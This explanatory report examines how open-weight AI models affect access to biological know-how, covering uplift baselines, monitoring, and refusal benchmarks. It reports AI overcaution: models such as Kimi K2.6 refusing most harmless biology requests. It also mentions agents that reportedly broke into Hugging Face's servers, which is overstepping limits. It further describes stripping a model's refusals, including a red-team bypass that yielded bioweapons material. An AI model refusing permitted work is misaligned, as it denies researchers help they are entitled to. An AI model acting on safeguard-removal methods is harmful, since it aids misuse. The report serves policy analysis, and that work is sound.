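# Open-weight AI models and access to help with biological work

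## Open weights, biological tasks and the people who do them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and people reach it only through a service such as a website or an app. Both kinds can explain a biology paper, suggest an experiment or help a student work out why a culture died. Researchers, hospital laboratories and schools benefit from that help, and someone who wanted to make a biological weapon might too. The developer of a closed model can watch for such a person and close their account, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this when people run the model on their own computers.

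It is unclear how much danger this adds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies put extra safeguards on the models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than finding it, and much of the argument over open weights is about how to act on that uncertainty. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models strengthen defenders and let outsiders find and repair faults. Days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, disputed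 that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

### What a download contains

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the output fits the training text, so whatever the model can do with biology depends on them.

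Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Anyone may download the model, but few people can run it at home, and the rest would have to pay to rent suitable machines. Many open-weight models are much smaller. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions one that runs on a farmer's phone without a signal and diagnoses disease from a photograph of a cassava leaf.

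People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. A fully open-source AI model would also come with its training code and enough information about its training data for someone else to build a similar model. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the data recipe. A Swiss public consortium released weights, data and training code together, but such releases are rare among the best-known models. CBS News describes Kimi as both open-weight and open source, but the second label is hard to reconcile with the licence of K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence requires a company that sells access to the model and earns over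 20 million dollars a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Without the data recipe, an outside evaluator cannot look up which biological texts the developer used in training, and has to test the model to find out what it can do in biology.

Licences can also forbid harmful uses. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that users may run, modify and redistribute Amazon's Ergo, subject to an acceptable use policy. But a licence can be enforced only if somebody can find the person who broke it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence expressly prohibited it.

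### Which safeguards travel with it

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining, until refusal becomes its usual response. They place others around the hosted service, including filters that scan questions and answers, staff who look into suspicious patterns, identity checks and account bans.

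A downloaded model comes only with the safeguards trained into it. Moonshot AI's latest model, for example, was available both on the company's hosted services and as a download within two weeks. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted model in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have blocked a user or added a filter for everyone overnight. It can still do that on its own service, but not on copies running on other people's machines. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, likewise says it can monitor requests and update protections in the cloud but loses most of this control once the weights are public.

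A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps its trained refusals, but they may not last. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog post for policy readers, explains that refusal training teaches a model to decline but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, can then remove the refusals, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for an innocent purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Some developers try to leave hazardous material out of the training data because a downloaded copy also lacks whatever the original model never learned.

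*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. It is impossible to work out from the percentage alone how many of those refusals come from the model's weights and how many from filters around them. Only refusals that come from the weights would matter to someone assessing a downloaded model.

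Closed models are not automatically safe either. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Safeguards also block some legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because, CBS News reports, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. A biologist studying a dangerous disease could plausibly have the same problem. But the developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice a failure and correct it.

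A cloud company can host an open-weight model and add its own filters, but these safeguards apply only to people who choose a filtered service.

### Kinds of biological work

Biologists divide their work into in silico tasks, which they do on a computer, and wet-lab tasks, which they do by hand with real materials. A model can help with both, but in different ways.

The simplest help is with finding knowledge, such as locating a paper, explaining a term or summarising what is known. Search engines and textbooks already do much of this. Planning means turning knowledge into a sequence of steps, with the right equipment, controls and timing. Troubleshooting means working out why a step failed. Computational design means proposing something new, such as an enzyme that works in cold water. It often relies on biological models, which developers train on DNA, RNA or protein data instead of ordinary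 text. In hands-on work, a chatbot can give advice or comment on a photograph while the person does the handling.

Good performance at one of these does not carry over to the rest. Suppose a student project has five stages, one of each sort, and the student's chances of getting through them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and, for the hands-on stage, 0.1. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of these, about 3.2%. A model that raised the chance of passing the knowledge stage from 0.9 to 1 would increase this to 3.6%, while doubling the chance of passing the hands-on stage would double it. Real stages are not independent. Good troubleshooting, for example, makes a student's second attempts at the bench more useful, which is one reason evaluators focus on it so much.

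The distinction also limits what readers can conclude from published scores. In a table that ITHome printed with the Kimi release, the open model K3.1 Pro scores 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, which puts it level with three leading closed models that score between 78.9 and 81.9. These scores don't show whether any of the four would help a person do laboratory work.

### Novices, trained people and experts

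Bench work requires tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down, such as knowing how a healthy culture looks, how firmly to press, or when a slightly odd result is worth worrying about. People usually acquire this skill by practising beside someone who already has it. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell.

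Some scholars regard tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, as the main obstacle to misuse and one that no chatbot removes. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, warns that getting from a molecule to a working virus is harder than it sounds, and the article lists diagnosing a failed experiment among the skills that a textbook alone cannot teach. This argument is weaker for know-how that is merely unwritten, or recorded in old forum posts and the footnotes of theses, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text may well supply it. Other laboratory know-how is physical and words convey it badly, though video can convey some of it. In the first randomised wet-lab trial of AI help for novices, which found no significant benefit from the models, participants rated YouTube their most useful resource.

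How much tacit knowledge matters depends on the user's training. A novice, someone with little or no laboratory training in biology, needs help with nearly everything, including working out what to ask. Novices also struggle to catch mistakes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. People with some training, such as a biology degree and a year or two of laboratory work, have the basic skills but lack some specific knowledge, and they can check a model's suggestions against their own experience. Experts need little instruction in their own field, but a model may still save them time, help with design or cover a neighbouring field.

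People disagree about which of these groups should worry officials most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its aims keeping dangerous capabilities from novices. The argument for this is that novices vastly outnumber virologists, so even a small chance of success for each could add up. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, suggests that people with an advanced degree in biology may be more likely to benefit from a model because they can use what it gives them. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the novice trial, says the field still lacks good data on whether AI makes the most difference when used by laboratory experts or by people who are just very good at using AI.

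### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The baseline is whatever the model is compared with, such as internet search or the models already available.

Take a class learning to prepare a slide of onion skin for a microscope. (The numbers here are invented.) Thirty students work with a textbook and internet search, and 12 produce a clear slide. Another thirty have the same resources and a new chatbot, and 15 succeed. As a formula,

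uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline alone,

which gives 50% − 40%, or 10 percentage points. Now change the baseline. If a third group had no help of any kind and only 3 students succeeded, the uplift over no help would be 40 points. If a fourth group had search and an older chatbot that anyone can already download, and 14 succeeded, the new chatbot's uplift over that would be about 3 points. The chatbot is the same in every comparison. A headline figure for uplift means very little until the reader knows the baseline.

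The example also shows other issues that come up in real studies. With thirty students in a group, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. An experienced technician would make a clear slide every time even without the chatbot, and so would show no uplift in success, though perhaps some in speed. If the researcher had set a written quiz about microscopes instead of asking for a slide, the chatbot might have looked far more useful than it was.

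### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy on the message board 4chan, and it spread through file-sharing networks. That July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, under the permissive MIT licence. Businesses installed it on their own systems, and cloud companies sold access to it without involving DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now offer open-weight models as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked open models on a general index of ability on 3 December 2026 and placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first, roughly three months behind the best closed models. The highest-ranked American open model was Ergo, which Amazon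 (2026) had published two days earlier and which was roughly six months behind. Their developers promote both models mainly for software and office work, so their rank on a general index is weak evidence of their ability in biology. DeepSeek has adopted a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable future models.

### What to ask before a release

Someone judging a release has to answer several questions in the right order. A test result is hard to interpret before the baseline is fixed, and debating restrictions is of little use before anyone knows what the model adds. They have to answer all of these questions before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

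1. What could people do with the downloaded weights that they could not do through a hosted service?
2. What would the same people use if the developer withheld this model? The answer sets the baseline, and with it the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what the baseline already allows.
3. How much better do people do with the model than with that baseline? Which people, and on which tasks? Has anyone measured it at the bench, or only on a computer?
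4. What will the model do once someone has removed its refusals?
5. Did the developer leave hazardous material out of the training data, and can a user put the knowledge back?
6. Could the developer widen access in steps, or give the model only to users it has checked, and keep most of the benefit?
7. What does the law require of the developer, and can anyone enforce it once copies are in circulation?

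## What changes when weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls what the copies refuse, who uses them, what they cost or how long they stay in use. Each loss of control benefits different people, some of whom could already get most of what they wanted from a closed model.

### Refusals

Removing a downloaded model's trained refusals takes some technical skill, but most users don't need that skill because other people publish altered copies. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models without refusals. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version like this. The search results probably include many small or duplicate models, so their number is a poor measure of danger. Still, a person with no technical training can find a model that rarely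 refuses.

Even unaltered copies may refuse very little. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but those refusals didn't last. Refusals might hold up better in biology, which these tests did not cover.

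People can talk closed models out of their refusals too. Publishing the weights mainly limits what the developer can fix afterwards. Mindgard took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 past its refusals, and says the model then offered material on bioweapons, among other things. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's warning when CBS News reported the story. Any fix Moonshot makes won't reach the copies of K2.6 that people have already downloaded.

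### What monitoring can catch

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of what a developer can learn by monitoring its own service. It describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. They were working scientists whose research could have led to treatments as well as weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. It withheld the names of the people and institutions, and did not claim that any of them meant harm.

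In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to study changes that would help a virus spread and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its users were and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

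In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A customer of a different reseller got more help from Opus 5, a much stronger model, which took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on dangerous viruses. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

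The remaining two cases concerned toxins, and the filters hardly intervened. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists working on new molecules. One user asked Claude to keep the identity of certain proteins vague in progress reports. To judge cases like these, Anthropic had to consider who the users were and how they reached the service, as well as what they asked.

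Bans did not work especially well. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days of being banned, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. But each return took some effort and gave Anthropic another chance to detect the operator.

If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer would have had no blocked request to investigate, no account to close and no way to restrict anyone to a weaker model. A funder, a colleague or a laboratory supplier might still have noticed the work. In a case outside biology described by Anthropic, a contractor used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, and the finished platform ran on local models. Banning the contractor stopped the work with Claude but left the platform running.

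Private use is most valuable to people who would lose something if a developer could see how they used a model, such as scientists in a secret state programme. Companies with trade secrets and hospitals with patient records benefit for the same reason.

The cases are also some evidence that open weights were not an easy substitute for closed models. These scientists went to a lot of trouble to reach closed models when anyone could download capable open ones. One settled for Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that the best open-weight models had probably overtaken by then on general tests. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice. Perhaps the closed models were more convenient, or the scientists couldn't run a large model themselves.

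Anthropic concludes from the cases that developers need to keep data and check who their users are. This conclusion suits its business, since it sells closed models. Outsiders can't check the details without the names. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more cautious and does not take the cases as evidence that biological threats assisted by Claude are imminent.

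The disclosure is also mostly about trained people in institutions. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. The experts' chief worry was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Anthropic's five cases provide little evidence about whether that is happening.

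### Price, hardware and skill

Publishing the weights also means the developer no longer controls the price of using the model. Anyone with suitable machines can run it for the cost of the computing, and hosting companies can compete to sell access.

AISI compared advertised prices for one of its longer tests, which simulates an attack on a company network and uses 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The test cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' own prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so it may have paid different amounts. These savings are negligible for a person with a few questions, but they matter to people who run automated agents for days or sort through thousands of candidate molecules.

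Using an open model through a hosting company is cheap but not private, because the company can keep records and close accounts. A user who wants privacy has to own or rent the machines, which is expensive for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill eighteen data-centre graphics cards of a common 80-gigabyte type, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. Servers for these cards usually hold eight, so a user would want three servers, or 24 cards.

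Prices vary between suppliers and change often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a card rents for $3 an hour and sells for $30,000. Then

renting costs 24 × $3 = $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day;

buying costs 24 × $30,000 = $720,000, before the rest of the servers, the electricity and the staff.

At these prices, buying the cards would cost as much as renting them for 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months of continuous use. Newer cards have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but each costs more.

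On these assumptions, an individual could afford to rent servers to run one of the largest open models for an afternoon, but only a well-funded laboratory, a company or a government would buy them. Renting also leaves a billing record with the cloud company, even if nobody there reads the customer's work. Spreading a model across three servers takes engineering experience that most biologists don't have. Smaller open-weight models avoid these problems because they can run on a good laptop, but they are usually less capable. For now, someone with little money who wants complete privacy will usually have to accept a weaker model. That person still needs a laboratory, materials and practice at the bench.

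### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic can retire a model, as it did with Sonnet 4, and its users then have to switch to another. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses this option when it publishes a model's weights. If tests later show that the model helps with dangerous biology more than its developer thought, the developer can delete its download page and ask Hugging Face to remove the model, but existing copies will keep circulating.

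A release is harder to judge when the weights are published, because some people will get the model later and may combine it with better tools or train it further on data that doesn't exist yet. An evaluator can test the model only with the tools available before release.

The same permanence is an advantage for scientists. A laboratory that saves the weights and its settings can repeat an analysis years later with the same model, but with a hosted model it has to trust that nothing important has changed. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to risky and harmless biology requests, checks for such changes in four closed models. It compares their results from May 2026 with a second run in July that used identical prompts and grading.

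### Laboratories that cannot use a closed service

Some laboratories are not allowed to send certain data, such as patient genomes, to an outside company or abroad. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, notes that Anthropic now requires queries to its Fable model to be retained for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. That is a reasonable precaution after a platform for virologists hid its traffic behind a service that kept no records. But it could prevent a hospital that is legally required to keep its data in-house from using the model. As developers monitor the use of closed models more closely, open-weight models will become more useful to laboratories with such restrictions.

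Location is another obstacle to access. Anthropic looked at a month of Claude use that it linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and counted about 35 separate projects, which were mainly routine civilian research. The scientists behind them were not permitted to use Claude. An open-weight model gives such scientists legitimate access, and it gives the same access to any colleagues whose work is more worrying.

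Cost is a weaker argument for publishing the weights of the largest models, because a laboratory that can't afford a subscription could not buy the 24 graphics cards needed to run one. Such a laboratory benefits from cheap hosting and from small models that it can run and adapt on machines it already has.

### Ordinary questions that models refuse

Biologists also turn to other models because closed ones refuse harmless questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its 141 prompts consist of 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ in the protein the user wants to work on. The benign version uses a human protein with no flagged biosecurity concern. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that requires high-level containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use version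 uses a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated organism. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals should reflect the apparent biological risk.

Nineteen models answered every prompt five times in May 2026, and a panel of three other AI models classified the answers. Weidener and colleagues also wrote fifteen prompts with an openly harmful aim, which a model should refuse. The table shows their results for eight of the models.

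| Model | Weights | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 32.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
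| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused most often, turning down nine in ten harmless requests. A biologist who downloaded it to avoid Claude's refusals would have been refused more often, at least until someone altered the model. Yet Mindgard bypassed its refusals in a week, so a high refusal rate on plain questions does not show that a model will resist someone determined.

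Biologists can also get answers from closed models. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed, each refused fewer than 4% of the benign prompts. Thirteen of the nineteen models, open and closed, refused 6% or less. The case for open weights is stronger when a laboratory can't use the permissive closed services or needs assurance that its model won't become stricter. Opus 4.7, for example, refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, nearly all of them benign, and was not more lenient on any prompt.

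Weidener and colleagues score how well a model tells the groups apart with

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model's J score is 0 if it refuses everything or answers everything. Grok 4.20 scores 0.79, the best result, and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04. Opus 4.7 scores 0.23, down from 0.67 for Opus 4.6. But J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. Someone designing a treatment for a dangerous infection would see some of these refusals as mistakes. No expert judged prompt by prompt whether a refusal was warranted.

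Refusals also vary with the task. The four Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Researchers increasingly let a language model run a chain of software tools, and one refusal can stop the chain. If the model has a one-third chance of refusing each step of a four-step project, independently of the other steps, the chance of finishing is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%.

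These figures warrant caution. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had met inconsistent refusals in their own work. They tested only protein design. They also reached every model through an online service, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's weights or from a filter around the model. Almost all the Claude refusals came with the same stated reason, a safety policy, which suggests standard filters more than case-by-case judgement.

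Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found similar refusal rates on a different set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Mahato adds that a laboratory building its own tool on a closed model can't get below the developer's refusal rate. The laboratory can add its own filter but can't restore an answer the developer has blocked. With downloaded weights, it could change the model itself.

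A model can refuse many dangerous requests and still give most of its ordinary help. SecureBio's *BioTIER* test has 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, leaving about a third without a refusal. This was the second-highest score among thirteen models, and it came with only a small loss on the harmless requests.

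### A lag of about four months

How much a downloaded model adds also depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI, reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards made the estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures are slightly higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimates of three months and about 7 points.

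AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can learn what those models make possible and act before similar abilities are available without safeguards. For example, an evaluator who finds a worrying biological ability in a closed model in January has until roughly May to warn officials, and open-weight developers have the same period to decide whether to release a model that matches it.

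Four months is enough time to repeat an evaluation or tighten a company's rules for screening customers, but it isn't much time to develop most biological defences. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation, and that was exceptionally fast. The four-month figure is also an average, so the actual gap can vary, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed ones.

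The lag varies by ability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number hides which abilities the models have. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warns against inferring anything about other fields from this result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber and about seven months for a test of interpreting photographs of furniture assembly. If open-weight models are especially weak at interpreting images, they may also lag by more than four months when helping a user with a photograph of a failed experiment.

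In other biological work, open-weight models may lag closed ones by less. Kimi K3.1 Pro already matched three leading closed models on one biology benchmark. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's research suggests that such training can help a model gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the answers contain little biology. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. The lag could instead grow if a developer leaves hazardous biology out of its training data.

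Estimates of the lag also compare models' capabilities without accounting for whether a model will help a particular user. The life scientists' platform that Anthropic found had a competitor's model ready for the questions that Claude refused. For a user in that position, an open-weight model that is several months behind but answers may already be more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

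## Choosing what to compare the model with

Someone who can't get an answer from one model will usually try another source, such as a different model, a search engine or a library. People who favour open release often argue that a model matters only for what it adds to these alternatives. If a would-be attacker could already learn everything the model explains, publishing it changes nothing for that person, and withholding it deprives other biologists of a useful tool. The argument is reasonable, but applying it requires deciding which alternatives to count.

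### An experiment without a search-only group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described an event at MIT where 17 people had between one and three hours to work out how a terrorist might obtain a dangerous virus. Some participants knew no biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not in virology. Each could search the web and questioned two versions of Llama 2, which in its largest size was then the largest language model with public weights. One was Meta's own version, and the other was a copy that outsiders had altered so that it rarely refused. Gopal and colleagues had trained this copy further on virology papers, but the extra training made no noticeable difference.

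Gopal and colleagues told participants to be open about their pretended intentions, and 11 of the 17 did so throughout. The instruction was meant to imitate a future model with excellent safeguards, since even Llama 2 could recognise a plainly malicious request. Meta's version refused almost all of these requests, while the altered copy tried to answer almost all of them. All but one participant found the altered copy much more helpful. Nobody gathered everything they would have needed, although one person came close, and participants lost a lot of time to invented references and false statements.

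Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models will enable more people to obtain such viruses, however good the safeguards are at release. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to do this.

The experiment is good evidence that people can remove a model's trained refusals once its weights are published. Altering the model cost about $200, whereas training it from scratch would have cost several million. But the experiment can't show how much the model added, because every participant had both versions and a search engine. People with search alone might have done just as well, or might have given up. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation. It reports an earlier classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned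 chatbots for an hour, and it too concludes that language models would make dangerous viruses widely accessible.

### The marginal risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps that a complete argument about an open release would need. They adapted the steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats.

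1. Identify the threat: who might misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone novice and a state laboratory are different threats.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as controls on buying materials, and how well they work.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, taking the existing risk and defences into account.
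5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, against these steps. Gopal and colleagues identified their threat clearly and described some existing defences, but did not carry out the other four steps. They did not compare the model with the internet, and they assumed that a closed model's safeguards would work, without considering how people get round them. Only one of the seven studies, about AI-generated images of child abuse, covered every step. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open weights make things worse.

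The framework doesn't always favour release. In two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from open models used to find software flaws, but considerable added risk from those used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They thought there was too little research to judge the added risk in biology.

Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but someone who opposes open release could use the same six steps. A more serious limitation, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, is that the framework doesn't show how to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

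The idea caught on quickly. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, used it in a 2024 report on open weights, and the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness this way. But most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

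### A sceptical review

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists four studies of whether language models help people find information and plan an attack. Only the exercise by Soice and colleagues made no comparison with the internet, and it reported the most worrying result. The research organisation RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published too little detail for anyone to judge the result.

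Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully help anyone plan an attack beyond what the internet already offered. They added that getting information is an early and fairly small part of carrying out an attack, which also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill. They were similarly unworried about biological models, which were unreliable even on ordinary scientific tasks and had little suitable training data.

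Both sides cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the laboratory skills for certain work with viruses. Gopal and colleagues write "as many as 30,000", and Peppin and colleagues write "only 30,000". Neither paper measured how many people the model would add to that number, which is what matters for a release.

The review is a useful correction to the early claims, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A small study can easily miss a modest benefit, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule one out. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. The models in these studies are also old now, and later controlled trials have tested stronger ones. Like Kapoor's group, Peppin's included staff of companies that publish open-weight models, in this case Cohere and Mistral. Peppin's group itself says it would be "irresponsible"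 to read its findings as a dismissal of the risk.

### Three possible baselines

Comparing a model with internet search shows how much language models have added to what people could do before such models existed. An official who wants to know how much the overall danger has risen needs this comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar starting point. It estimates the risk of an attack without language models, from historical cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. The comparison has become harder to set up in experiments because many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links, and researchers have to decide whether to switch this off.

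Comparing the model with the best open-weight model already available shows what its release would immediately change. This is the relevant comparison for a developer asking whether withholding one model would achieve anything. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the standard as a "moving target" that OpenAI applied without outside oversight.

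This comparison can also miss differences in access if it covers only ability. A new model may be no better at biology than the largest open model but small enough to run on a laptop, so people who could never have used the large one can use it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that must hold for a second dangerous model to add no risk beyond the first. People with bad intentions must know about the first model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the conditions apply equally well to publishing weights.

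Comparing the open model with closed models and their safeguards shows how much help publishing the weights adds to what people can already get through hosted access. The evaluator has to test the closed models as a determined user would, facing refusals and bans but able to exploit known weaknesses. Giving up at the first refusal would make the open model look more dangerous than it is, and ignoring the safeguards would make it look safer.

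The result of a comparison can also go out of date, because developers can withdraw a closed model but not the downloaded copies of an open one. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a model only with others already available. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a popular closed model gives the same dangerous help as a planned open release, and concludes that the release adds no risk. If the closed model's developer fixes the fault in April, downloaded copies of the open model will offer help that people can no longer get elsewhere.

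Developers often don't say which comparison they made. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers ask people to plan a harmless experiment, such as measuring how temperature affects the growth of yeast, and count how many produce a workable plan. The closed models in this example are the most capable, but they refuse some questions. The numbers are invented.

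| What people can use | Share who complete the task | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search alone | 20% | 13 points |
| Search and closed models with safeguards | 27% | 6 points |
| Search and the best open model already available | 30% | 3 points |
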